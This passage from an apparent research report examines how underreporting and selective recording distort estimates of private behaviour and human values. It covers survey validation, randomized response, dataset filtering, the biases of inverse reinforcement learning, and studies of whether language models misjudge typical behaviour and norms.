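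The researchers retested 761 of them four years later. According to *Words versus Strands* (2024), the share with cocaine in their hair rose from 9% to 23%, and underreporting of cocaine rose from 30% to 60%. Self-reported use therefore rose from about 6% to 9%. Applying a correction calculated at age 20 to the reports at age 24 would have given an estimate of 13% using cocaine, a little over half the share who tested positive.

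Hair tests can also be wrong. Someone who denies using a drug in good faith can test positive because of contaminated surroundings or because a pill contained something other than what the seller promised. Steinhoff and colleagues found that people who denied use tended to have less of the drug in their hair, which fits these explanations as well as it fits concealment by occasional users. Tests can also miss real use. In *Recreational Drug Use at a Music Festival*, 141 people said they had used cocaine, but hair tests confirmed only 53 of them. Probably few of the other 88 made it up. *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* concludes that hair is an unreliable measure of drug use in the general population.

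Older work is just as mixed. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes studies in Chicago where tests detected considerably more cocaine and heroin use than people reported, but less marijuana use. It also describes a national study that compared self-reports with urine tests and concluded that most people aged 12 to 25 reported their recent drug use accurately. There is therefore good evidence that some groups heavily underreport cocaine use, but poor evidence that people heavily underreport drug use in general.

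Researchers can estimate drug use from sewage without asking people about it. They measure a drug's breakdown product in the water, multiply by the amount of water each person uses and by a factor for how the body processes the drug, then divide by a typical dose. *Comparison of self-reported survey and wastewater-based epidemiology measures of cocaine use* (McCulloch, Bergen-Cico and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from four sites around an American university's dormitories. Two of the sites had a concentration of 60 nanograms per liter, which works out to between 0.6 and 1.9 doses a day per 1,000 students. The range is wide because the researchers had to assume both the flow of water and the size of a dose.

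McCulloch and colleagues estimated from wastewater that 0.12% of students used cocaine, and their survey gave 0.13%. The survey figure is one student out of 762, and they acknowledge that the match could be a coincidence. The two numbers also measure different things, because wastewater shows how much of a drug a community uses but not how many people use it. The one student reported using cocaine several times a week, while about 3% of the students had used it at some point that semester. If that 3% took one dose a month each, about 0.1% of students would take a dose on an average day, which would produce nearly the same wastewater estimate.

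Wastewater monitoring can cover many people. *High temporal resolution monitoring of illicit drug consumption across England* reports on 15 treatment plants serving 21% of the country's population, where researchers found traces of 18 of the 20 drugs they looked for.

### Estimating a secret without learning it

In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), Tourangeau and Yan reviewed decades of research and concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common, mostly deliberate and largely situational. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble if someone else finds out. How much they edit depends on whether they have anything embarrassing to report and on how the questions are asked.

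If people lie because an honest answer would expose them, a researcher can try to ask in a way that protects them. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a method for doing this, now called randomized response. Each person spins a spinner that only they can see. It points to "I have done this" with probability *p*, and otherwise to "I have not done this". The person says only whether the statement is true of them, so a "yes" could come from someone who has done it or someone who hasn't.

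Let π be the share of people who have done it. They say yes when the spinner lands on the first statement, and everyone else says yes when it lands on the second, so the expected share of yes answers, λ, is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimate:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

This works for any *p* except one half, where the answers carry no information. Suppose the spinner lands on "I have done this" 70% of the time, and 380 of 1,000 people say yes. The estimate is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 20%. The researcher still knows little about any one person, because a "yes" raises the chance that the person has done it from 20% to (0.7 × 0.2) / 0.38, or 37%.

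The protection makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is √(λ(1 − λ)/n) / |2p − 1|, which here is 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The survey would need about nine times as many people to match that precision. It could still be the better choice. If people admitted the behavior only 40% of the time, as with abortion in the face-to-face interviews, a direct question would give 8% however many people the researcher asked.

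The method depends on people following the rules, though, and someone who has never done the thing may dislike having to say "yes" because of a spinner. Suppose a tenth of the sample says "no" regardless. The share of yes answers drops from 38% to 34.2%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 10.5%, hardly better than asking directly. If enough people do this, the estimate becomes negative.

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides people into two groups. One group gets a list of, for example, four harmless statements, such as "I have been to a football game". The other gets the same list plus a sensitive one. People say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.1, the difference of 0.2 means that about 20% of people have done the sensitive thing.

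This method is easier to explain but even less precise. With 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points either way. Anyone for whom every statement is true reveals the behavior by answering "five", so they have a reason to say "four". The extra item may also change how people answer the others. Both methods produce a percentage for a group, so they can show that a behavior is common, but not what led anyone to do it or how they felt afterward.

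### Searches and conversations with chatbots

Search logs contain many things that people would not tell an interviewer. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Many of the searches were about illness, sex or crime.

However, people can search for something without doing it. Someone who looks up how to get abortion pills may be pregnant, or may be a student, a worried father or a legislator. Search counts also include repeated searches by frightened people and miss people who already know what to do. Google once tried to track influenza from searches, and in early 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official one. Healthy people who had seen alarming news about the flu probably made many of the searches. Search counts are likely to be less accurate for behavior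 that people find fascinating or routine.

Chatbot conversations offer more context, since people often explain why they are asking. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found details of sexual preferences and drug habits. But people also use chatbots to write fiction, play roles and test what the program will say, so a request about cocaine may not reflect the user's own drug use. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers collect their conversations in exchange for free access, so people with the most to hide may have avoided the service.

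### What dataset builders take out

Developers often remove frank public writing about private, stigmatized or illegal behavior from their datasets. C4, a collection of web text that Google researchers built in 2019, excluded every page containing any word from a list of "dirty" and "naughty" terms. The list included "rape", so the filter would remove a survivor's account that used the word, along with pornography.

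*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the pages that the filter excluded. Only about 31% were in largely sexual groups, and the rest included text on medicine, law and religion. Pages mentioning gay and lesbian people were especially likely to be removed, though many were neither sexual nor offensive. Among documents that software classified by dialect, the filter removed 42% of those in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6% of those in White-aligned English.

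Most later filters are less crude. RefinedWeb, a 2023 collection, blocked adult websites by address instead of banning words in the text, partly because of such findings. This approach can keep a frank page on a health forum while removing a pornography site. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models still describes using word counts, to catch adult sites missing from its blocklists. For Apertus, an open Swiss model from 2025, filters removed toxic and personally identifying content, as well as pages from sites that had since told AI crawlers to stay away.

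Removing identifying details from a text need not remove the behavior it describes. In FineWeb, a large web collection from 2024, placeholders replace email addresses and some IP addresses, but a story about an affair stays intact. A toxicity filter might delete the same story because it contains insults, which would also remove some evidence of how people quarrel.

### Rare in the data, or strange in the data

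A behavior that seldom appears in the data looks rare. When the recorded cases differ from the unrecorded ones, a model may learn a false picture of what the behavior involves, even if it has plenty of examples.

The validation studies suggest that records overrepresent both more serious acts and people who break other rules. In the survey interviews, women reported 78% of abortions at 13 weeks or later but only about 35% of earlier ones. If one abortion in ten is that late, about one in five reported abortions would be. Police also hear about a larger share of aggravated assaults than of simple ones. In Zurich, among people whose hair tested positive for drugs, those who had broken other rules were more likely to admit using them, so the users who admitted it would look more delinquent than users in general.

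Public text probably exaggerates how extreme such behavior usually is, although nobody has measured by how much. People who take cocaine at a few parties and then lose interest have little reason to write about it, while someone who loses a job and a marriage to it may write a memoir. Crime news concentrates on the worst cases, such as homicide. Pornography shows sex staged for viewers, and couples seldom publish accounts of their ordinary sex lives. Collecting more of the same material makes the behavior look more common without making the picture of it more accurate.

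Filtering pornography out of a dataset removes text that misrepresents sex, but also leaves less text about sex overall. The remaining text may come mostly from clinics and advice columns, where people write because something has gone wrong.

### The case for leaving gaps

People often have good reasons for keeping these things to themselves, and a more complete record could hurt them. A log of searches for abortion pills could become evidence in a prosecution. Removing names may not be enough to protect people. Within days of AOL's release, *New York Times* reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Language models can also repeat passages from their training text, so a private confession might reach people the writer never meant to tell.

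Data about groups carries a similar but smaller risk. McCulloch and colleagues warn that careless handling of wastewater results could stigmatize a dormitory, even though the samples don't identify anyone in it.

When abortions go unreported, a woman may think abortion is much rarer than it is and feel more alone, and a model trained on the same incomplete records could give her the same false impression. Researchers who rely on incomplete pregnancy data can also reach wrong conclusions about contraception or infertility, and the errors are worst for the groups that report least.

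Much of this harm comes from not knowing how common something is, and correcting that doesn't require anyone's private writing. A model can learn from a published estimate that about 18% of American pregnancies in one period ended in abortion, without seeing any patient's records. Understanding why people made their choices takes personal accounts, but some people are willing to give these anonymously for that purpose. Their accounts would also be a skewed sample, since volunteers differ from people who stay silent. But private messages would be skewed in their own way, and their writers never agreed to have them collected, so this is a weaker reason to collect them than it may seem.

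## What goes wrong when values are inferred from selected records?

Inverse reinforcement learning treats common choices as preferred ones, so a program that learns from selected records will overestimate how much people value the acts they are most likely to record. Under the standard model of choice, a simple formula gives the size of this error. The derivations and numerical examples below are original to this report unless credited to a source.

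### How recording rates turn into values

In the noisily rational choice model, a person chooses act *a* with probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is the act's value to that person and a higher β means more consistent choices.

Let r(a) be the recording rate of act *a*. The act's share of the dataset is then proportional to how often people do it multiplied by its recording rate. Since r(a) equals exp(log r(a)), using natural logarithms, the product fits into a single exponent:

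recorded share of *a* ∝ exp(βU(a)) × r(a) = exp(βU(a) + log r(a))

A program that ignores selection assumes that the recorded share is proportional to exp(βÛ(a)), where Û(a) is its estimate of the act's value. Matching the two exponents and dividing by β gives

Û(a) = U(a) + (1/β) log r(a) + constant

The constant is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect comparisons between acts. The middle term does affect them, because it lowers the apparent value of rarely recorded acts the most. Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

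Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey these methods alongside economists' models of choice and show that the two fields rely on nearly the same formula. They describe estimation from a random sample of people's sequences of choices, which web data doesn't provide. They also point out that a program can always reproduce observed behavior perfectly by setting the reward for each choice to the logarithm of how often people make it. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the inferred values are right. The program could even predict new records accurately if people kept selecting them in the same way.

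### Television and hiking

Suppose people spend 95% of their free evenings watching television and 5% hiking. They rarely record an evening of television, but they post one hike in ten.

| | Television | Hiking |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings, out of 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Recording rate (%) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Recorded evenings | 95 | 500 |
| Share of the record (%) | 16 | 84 |

People's actual behavior implies that television is worth more than hiking by log(95/5), or 2.9, in units of 1/β. But hiking is recorded at 100 times the rate of television, which adds log 100, or 4.6, to its apparent value. The program therefore estimates that hiking is worth 1.7 more than television, the reverse of people's actual preference.

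The reversal doesn't depend on β, which scales both numbers equally. It happens whenever the ratio of the recording rates is greater than 19, the ratio of the actual frequencies. If people were only ten times as likely to record a hike as to record watching television, the record would still show a preference for television, but a much weaker one.

If people never record an act, the logarithm of its recorded frequency is minus infinity, and the program may conclude that nobody would ever do it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a related mistake, in which a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In one of its simulations, the person takes the name of a square called the goal to mean that routes should end there, and considers only those routes, while the robot also considers others. A robot in that position may think the person rejected a route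 they never considered. Similarly, a program that knows people could sit quietly for an hour, but has no recording of anyone doing so, may conclude that they hate it.

### The same problem in econometrics

Economists have long worked with data that overrepresent some choices, often by design. A researcher studying train passengers can find plenty at a station, whereas a random sample of households might contain only a few. *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (Hosek, 1979) describes this as letting the sampling rate depend on the choice people made. The classic paper on the method is *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977).

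*The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) explains a result that Manski and Lerman credit to McFadden. In these models, the value of an option is a constant plus the effects of things like price and travel time. McFadden showed that in a plain logit model, another name for the noisily rational choice model, ignoring the sampling rates shifts only the constants, and the other estimates are still correct. Each constant shifts by log r(a), the logarithm of that option's sampling rate, which is the same shift that makes hiking look better than television.

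McFadden's result means that selected records can still show how circumstances affect people's choices. Suppose rain cuts hiking from 5% of evenings to 1%. The odds of television over hiking rise from 19 to 99, a factor of 5.2. With the same recording rates as before, 100,000 rainy evenings produce 99 records of television and 100 of hikes. The odds in the record also rise by a factor of 5.2, so the program correctly learns how much rain reduces the odds of hiking. It is wrong only about the baseline preference, and so infers that people like a wet hike about as much as an evening of television.

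The inference works only if people post wet hikes at the same rate as dry ones. Suppose they post 10% of their dry hikes but only 2% of their wet ones, because the photos are gray. If they took 1,000 wet hikes, the record will contain 20 of them instead of 100, and the program will overestimate the effect of rain on the odds of hiking by a factor of five.

The result also fails when some options are closer substitutes than others. Bierlaire and colleagues simulated 507,600 Swiss travelers choosing between a car, a regular train and a planned high-speed train, with the car and the regular train as close substitutes. They drew samples in which 60% of travelers took the regular train, compared with 13% in the simulated population. When the analysis ignored the sampling, most of the model's estimates were significantly wrong, not only the constants.

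Survey researchers also have the advantage of knowing their sampling rates, because they set them. Nobody knows what share of hikes ends up in a training set. According to Bierlaire and colleagues, a plain logit model can be used to estimate only the sum of the constant and the log sampling rate, so separating the two requires outside information. For the same reason, a collection of hiking videos can't show whether people like hiking or like posting about it.

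### When selection does no harm

Selection does no harm if people record the options being compared at equal rates, even if they record other options at different rates. For example, if people are about equally unlikely to post about watching a comedy or a drama, the few posts that exist could show which they prefer.

Rawat and Rust describe the use of inverse reinforcement learning to infer travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which they believe is the largest published use of the method. A navigation app can log a trip whichever way the driver turns, so it should be about equally likely to record a trip on any of the competing routes. The main exception would be familiar shortcuts, if drivers take them with the app off.

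Overrepresenting some people is less harmful than overrepresenting some choices, as long as the model accounts for how those people differ. A dataset with too many young city dwellers can still give correct estimates of what they prefer, but those estimates are misleading if applied to everyone.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a program using the noisily rational model will identify the best course of action, even if that model of behavior is wrong, as long as the best act in each situation is always the one that appears most often. Unequal recording rates can break this condition, and even small differences can do so when people only slightly prefer the best act. If people record one act twice as often as another, it will appear more often in the record unless they choose the other at least twice as often.

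A program that has to weigh risks needs to know more than which option a person likes best. Skalse and Abate prove that it can rank every possible plan correctly only if people follow the noisily rational model exactly, though the program may be wrong about β. Suppose that out of 1,000 evenings, someone cooks on 600, orders takeout on 300 and skips dinner on 100. The record includes 5% of the home-cooked dinners and 1% of the other evenings, so it shows 30, 3 and 1, which is still the correct order. But if the program must choose between takeout for certain and a coin toss between a home-cooked dinner and none, the model favors takeout when applied to all 1,000 evenings and the coin toss when applied to the record.

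The value of each option is the logarithm of its frequency, and the value of the coin toss is the average of its two outcomes. With the real frequencies, the coin toss is worth 5.5 and takeout 5.7, so takeout is better. With the recorded frequencies, the coin toss is worth 1.7 and takeout 1.1. The program would choose the coin toss because it overestimates how much this person loves to cook.

### Whole days and long videos

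People often decide whether to post after a whole day or project, so the recording rate applies to the entire sequence of acts. If outcomes are certain, the formula has the same form as before. A program that assigned a value to each complete sequence would infer the sequence's true value plus (1/β) times the log of its recording rate.

Most inverse reinforcement learning programs assign a reward to each step and add the rewards up. The log of the recording rate can be split into steps this way only if the rate is a product of separate factors, one for each step. That could happen if a vlogger had a fixed chance of abandoning the video at each dull moment, but not if a combination of steps makes a day worth posting.

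Suppose a woman has no preference between healthy and unhealthy food, so over 4,000 days she eats each combination of lunch and dinner 1,000 times. She posts 10% of the days when both meals were healthy and 1% of the others. The record contains 100 days with two healthy meals and 10 of each other combination. Lunch is healthy on 110 of these 130 days, or 85%, and so is dinner.

A program that gives each meal its own reward would infer that she strongly prefers healthy food, choosing it 85% of the time whatever her other meal is. In fact, she chooses it half the time. The inference doesn't fit the record either, because on recorded days with an unhealthy dinner, only half the lunches were healthy. A more flexible program could fit the record exactly by adding a bonus for days when both meals are healthy, but that bonus would reflect her posting habits rather than her tastes.

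### Stunts that usually fail

Whether an act is recorded can also depend on how it turned out. Suppose a performer attempts a stunt that succeeds 10% of the time, and uploads 50% of her successes and 2% of her failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, she succeeds 100 times and uploads 50 of those attempts, and fails 900 times and uploads 18. The success rate among her uploads is 50 out of 68, or 74%.

This leads a program to misjudge why she does it. Let S be how much she values succeeding and C how much she minds failing, both compared with not trying. The attempt is worthwhile if 0.1 × S is greater than 0.9 × C, so S must be more than nine times C. A program that takes the success rate from the videos will calculate that S needs to be only 0.36 times C. It understates the minimum by a factor of 25, the ratio of the two upload rates.

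In the hiking example, selection made people seem keener than they are, but here it makes the performer seem less keen. The program may infer that she minds failing more than she values success, when she must value success at least nine times as much as she minds failing to accept a 10% chance. It could then recommend the stunt to someone who cares equally about both, for whom it is a good bet at 74% but a bad one at 10%. If the performer also overestimates her chances, though, she may value success less than the nine-times figure implies.

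Skalse and Abate prove a more general version of this problem. To guarantee that the inferred values lead to the right decisions, nearly all such programs need the correct probabilities of each act's outcomes. Their theorem concerns exact agreement, and they expect slightly wrong probabilities to do little damage, but a success rate of 74% instead of 10% is a large error.

### Mistaking luck for skill

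Programs that copy successful attempts make a similar mistake. Developers train them to predict which action someone took from the result that followed, then have them take the actions predicted for a good result. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this fails when results depend partly on chance.

One simple test offers three actions. One always earns a point. The other two are gambles, one of which earns a point half the time but loses 2.5 points on average. If the three actions are equally common in the data, a third of the attempts that earned exactly one point were lucky gambles. A program that copies those attempts will keep gambling. Decision Transformer, a well-known method that does this, averaged −0.02 points at best, while always taking the safe action would have earned 1.

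More data doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Paster and colleagues increased the training data from 250,000 steps to 5 million, and the copying program did no better. They prove that copying attempts selected by their result works reliably only if the selection doesn't change what seems to follow from each action. Selecting winning gambles violates this condition because it makes gambles seem to win every time.

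Their solution groups similar attempts and scores each one by its group's average result, so a lucky gamble gets the same score as similar gambles that failed. This works because their data include the losing gambles in the right proportion. It wouldn't help a program that learned from the stunt videos, in which 74% of attempts succeed.

The lack of recorded failures also affects current video models. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests models that generate video of what might happen next on the road, so that a self-driving car can compare actions before taking one. Driving datasets contain almost no crashes, because crashes are rare and the drivers who collect the data usually avoid them. The researchers gave two models, Vista and GEM, a frame from each of 100 real accidents about half a second before the collision, along with the path the car took. Vista generated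 a collision in 9 cases and GEM in 12. In one case, Vista made an approaching van vanish. A third model, also trained on accident videos, generated a collision in 86 cases.

These errors led to bad decisions. The researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van and used the models to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the system using Vista chose to brake at 30% of the decision points, while the system using the third model braked at all of them.

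The third model may owe some of its advantage to other differences. Its accident videos came from the same collection as the test cases, though they were different clips, and its training gave extra weight to other road users. It generated a collision in 8% of the uneventful clips from that collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. About half of its training samples came from the accident collection. These samples helped it recognize when a crash was coming, but they would make its training data a poor guide to how often people crash.

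Selected data can be useful for a system that only has to act well. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers datasets that contain only competent behavior, or in which someone stepped in to prevent disasters. A method that stays close to such data can perform well even if its reward is wrong, because most of the behavior it could copy is reasonably good. A robot trained on records of successful omelet-making might make good omelets, but its reward would still be poor evidence of what cooks value.

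### Isn't uploading a choice too?

One reply is that people's choices about what to upload also reveal their values. If they post hikes and not evenings of television, they presumably care more about the hikes. On this view, the extra weight on hikes in the record is information about values and doesn't need correcting.

The noisily rational model can describe this choice too. Let V(a) be what a person gains by posting act *a* instead of keeping it private, after subtracting the trouble of filming it. The probability of posting is then 1 / (1 + exp(−βV(a))). When people rarely post, the logarithm of this probability is close to βV(a). Putting that into the earlier formula gives

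Û(a) ≈ U(a) + V(a) + constant

The reply is partly right because the program has learned something about values, but it has added the value of being seen doing something to the value of doing it. In the example, people gain about 4.7 more, in units of 1/β, from posting a hike than from posting an evening of television, which outweighs the 2.9 by which they prefer television. A program that used the sum to plan someone's evening at home would recommend a hike.

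People may also hike partly because they want an audience. If they consider the possibility of posting when they decide what to do, the model implies that this adds −(1/β) log(1 − r(a)) to the value of the act. For hikes, which are recorded 10% of the time, this is only about 0.1, so without an audience, hikes would fall from 5% of evenings to about 4.5%. The wish for an audience therefore explains most of why hikes are so common in the record, even though it explains little of why these people hike.

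An influencer's behavior could depend much more on her audience. Suppose she hikes every other evening and posts 90% of her hikes, but hardly ever posts about television. In the same model, she would hike only about one evening in eleven if she couldn't post. This differs from altering an act to teach viewers something, because the hike itself may be the same with or without an audience.

The recording rate also reflects other people's choices. A hike reaches a training set only if the hiker posts it, a crawler saves it and a filter keeps it, so the recording rate is the product of three probabilities. Its logarithm is the sum of three terms, and only the term for posting depends on the hiker's values. If a developer's filter is more likely to keep clips with a lot of movement, a program that ignores selection will count the filter's effect as a human preference for hiking.

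To separate how much people value doing something from how much they value being seen doing it, researchers need data from outside the record. Counts of how often people hike, whether or not they post about it, would reveal the recording rate, but someone has to collect them. Comparing the photos people post with the ones they keep private on their phones would also help, because it shows what they want others to see. It would still leave out anything they didn't photograph, which usually includes watching television.

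Researchers can also observe the same people with and without an audience. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that a program can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by observing them in two environments where their actions have sufficiently different consequences. For example, a researcher could compare how people spend their evenings before and after they delete their social media accounts. If they hike as often as before, they probably weren't hiking for the audience. But people who delete their accounts may be changing their lives in other ways, so it would be better to pay a randomly chosen group to stop posting for a few months and let their phones log how often they hike.

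## Do models misjudge how people typically behave and what they value?

Language models learn from complaints, advice and published statistics as well as counts of what people did, so they might avoid the mistakes of a program that fits a formula to posts about hiking, or make different ones. To find out, researchers ask models what people do or think and compare the answers with results from surveys and experiments. Models often misjudge people in these tests, but it is harder to show that selection in the records causes these errors.

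### Norms in 90 societies

The broadest recent test uses the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The scenarios placed 15 behaviors, such as kissing and reading a newspaper, in ten situations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked four models to estimate each scenario's average rating in each society.

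| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the measured spread (%) | Correlation with the measured differences between societies | Average rating compared with respondents' (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47 | 0.33 | −0.44 |

The models underestimated how much societies differ, and they were poor at identifying which ones were more accepting of a given behavior. The second problem is more serious. When estimates correlate only weakly with the real values, the error is smallest if they are nearly the same for every society. By that standard, the models' estimates varied too much, even though they varied less than the real values. With a correlation of 0.27, the spread that minimizes the squared error is only 27% of the real one, but GPT-5's was 49%.

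The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting but poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. The survey had asked respondents what someone who disapproved of a behavior would say was wrong with it. The more often they answered "vulgar", rather than inconsiderate or senseless, the more accurate the models were on that behavior, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviors.

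Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences when vulgarity is involved. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since a travel writer may warn visitors about kissing in public but is unlikely to tell them where they can read a newspaper. But the study covered only 15 behaviors and did not measure how often people write about each one.

All four models also rated the scenarios as less acceptable than the respondents did. The respondents' average age was 28 and about 70% were students, so a sample with more older people might have given ratings closer to the models'.

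Within a single country, models can be very accurate. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which models estimated everyday norms in the United States better than most human participants did. When Eriksson and colleagues asked the four models to rate the scenarios without naming a society, three gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's ratings were closest to its estimates for another society, with the United States second. Someone who asks a model whether a behavior is acceptable without saying where will therefore tend to get the model's idea of American norms.

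### How Americans spend a day

*XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 4,307 people from the American Time Use Survey. These people spent an average of 578 minutes a day on sleep and personal care, 266 on leisure, 247 on work and 349 on everything else. The researchers gave five models each person's age, education, earnings, sex, race and marital status, and had them divide up that person's day.

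They then fitted the same choice model to the people's days and to the models' answers. Each activity has a weight that depends on the person's characteristics, and its share of the day is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. The test therefore measures whether a model's answers reflect how the days of different kinds of people differ. A model could pass and still be wrong about how long the average American works.

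Claude 3.7's weights were closest to the human ones. Its similarity was 0.78 for work, where 1 means the same pattern and negative values mean a roughly opposite one. GPT-4o's weights were moderately similar to the human ones for all three activities the researchers compared, while Qwen-2.5's similarity was negative for all three.

Excluding groups with very few people in the sample, the models' largest errors were about Black and married people. In the survey, being Black was associated with more leisure, sleep and work relative to other activities, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 all associated it with less leisure. Living with a spouse was associated with less of all three, presumably because the other activities include much of the housework and childcare. The models' weights for living with a spouse were also far off.

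The exact sizes of these errors are hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues say they set the weight of "other activities" to zero, but under their formula this would leave no time for those activities, although people spent almost six hours a day on them. They may have fixed that weight at some other value. All five models are also old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

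### Simulated people who are too alike

Researchers also use language models in place of human participants in experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that simulated groups often respond to an experiment in the right direction but vary too little from person to person. General models also exaggerate socially desirable traits when they score people's personalities from their writing.

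When simulated people vary too little, effects look larger than they are, because psychologists usually divide the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread within the groups. Suppose two groups of real people give average ratings of 4.0 and 4.3, with a spread of 1, so the standardized effect is 0.3. If simulated people have the same two averages but a spread of only 0.2, the effect becomes 1.5.

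Ye and colleagues built Chiron to correct these faults by further training a language model on questionnaires, personal writing and 63 social science experiments. The training data included simulated participants whose answers they had constructed to match the averages and spreads in published results. They compared Chiron with leading general models.

| | Chiron | Leading general models |
|---|---|---|
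| Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers and choices, in 29 domains | 0.504 | 0.393 to 0.418 |
| Correlation between inferred traits and people's own reports | 0.390 | 0.320 to 0.353 |
| Average error in standardized effects, from experiments not used in training | 0.224 | 1.254 to 3.895 |

Most of the improvement is in predicting the size of effects, which depends heavily on getting the spread right. Individuals remain hard to predict, and Chiron was still wrong about half the time.

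Ye and colleagues blame post-training for the general models' errors. Developers reward answers that human raters consider helpful, normal or socially desirable, and nothing in that process rewards a model for preserving the differences between people. Combining many raters' judgments also favors the majority's preferences. This explanation is plausible, but Chiron's success is not evidence for it, because training on human data should reduce such errors whether they came from post-training or from gaps in the original training text.

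### Do models expect people to be too rational?

In an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, most people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. A model that assumes people maximize their average winnings would predict the opposite.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues compared the predictions of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models with a large dataset of people's choices between gambles. The models' predictions were closer to the choices that would maximize average winnings than to the choices people actually made.

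The models did much better in a second test, which involved inferring what someone wants from their choices. Their inferences correlated strongly with those of human participants, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Models may therefore have learned what people believe about each other instead of how people behave. Written records could easily produce this error, since people who explain a decision usually give reasons for it, even if they made it on impulse.

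Newer work has not settled whether the error persists. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how rational models themselves are. Models scored high overall, especially larger ones, and groups of models were more cooperative and more alike than groups of people. But a model can reason well about gambles and still predict correctly that many people don't, so these scores don't replicate the finding about models' predictions of people, which still rests on models from 2024.

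### Answers that lean toward the ideal

If a model has learned more about how people should live than how they do, its answers about typical behavior may be skewed toward the ideal. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adapting a study of what comes to people's minds. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, such as hours of television a day, the ideal amount, and a single sample. In 24 of 36 categories, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average.

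Their figures suggest a simpler explanation for this early result. The average sample was between 2 and 4 for 25 of the 36 quantities, regardless of what the quantity was.

| Quantity | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | GPT-4's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144 | 30 | 3.1 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
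| Times a computer crashes in a week | 0.6 | 0 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 answered 3.7 calories a day, which is nobody's ideal. It seems to have tended to give small numbers, and these usually fell on the ideal side of the average because the ideal was lower than the average for 30 of the 36 quantities. A program that always answered "3" would have been on that side for 26 quantities, two more than GPT-4.

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), the later version of the work, answers part of this objection. The researchers replaced the request for a sample with an ordinary question, such as "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?", and extended the list to 500 quantities. For 304 of the 444 quantities they could compare (68%), the sample fell on the ideal side. The original 36 quantities remain in an appendix, with samples still near 3.

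However, the new test still counts only the direction of each answer, and a model's answers can lean toward the ideal even when it judges typical behavior correctly. Suppose nine drivers get no parking tickets in a year and a tenth gets ten. The average is one, but the typical driver gets none, which is also the ideal. A model that answers "none" describes the typical driver accurately, yet its answer falls on the ideal side of the average. For many bad habits, a few people likewise account for much of the total. Comparing quantities that people ideally want more of with those they want less of would help to distinguish this effect from misjudgment.

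The same weakness affects a test in which GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated patients' recovery times. Its estimates differed from the average in the direction of the ideal for 26 of 35 sets of symptoms. But the ideal time was shorter than the average for 30 of the 35, so a general tendency to give short times would also explain the result.

An experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing" is more convincing. Sivaprasad and colleagues showed GPT-4 the hours that 100 people spent glubbing, which averaged 45, and a grade for each person. They then asked it to pick a sample number of hours. Its picks averaged 46.7 when longer hours earned better grades, 36.5 when shorter hours did, and 45 when the best grades went to people near the average. GPT-4 reported the average for the 100 people correctly in every version.

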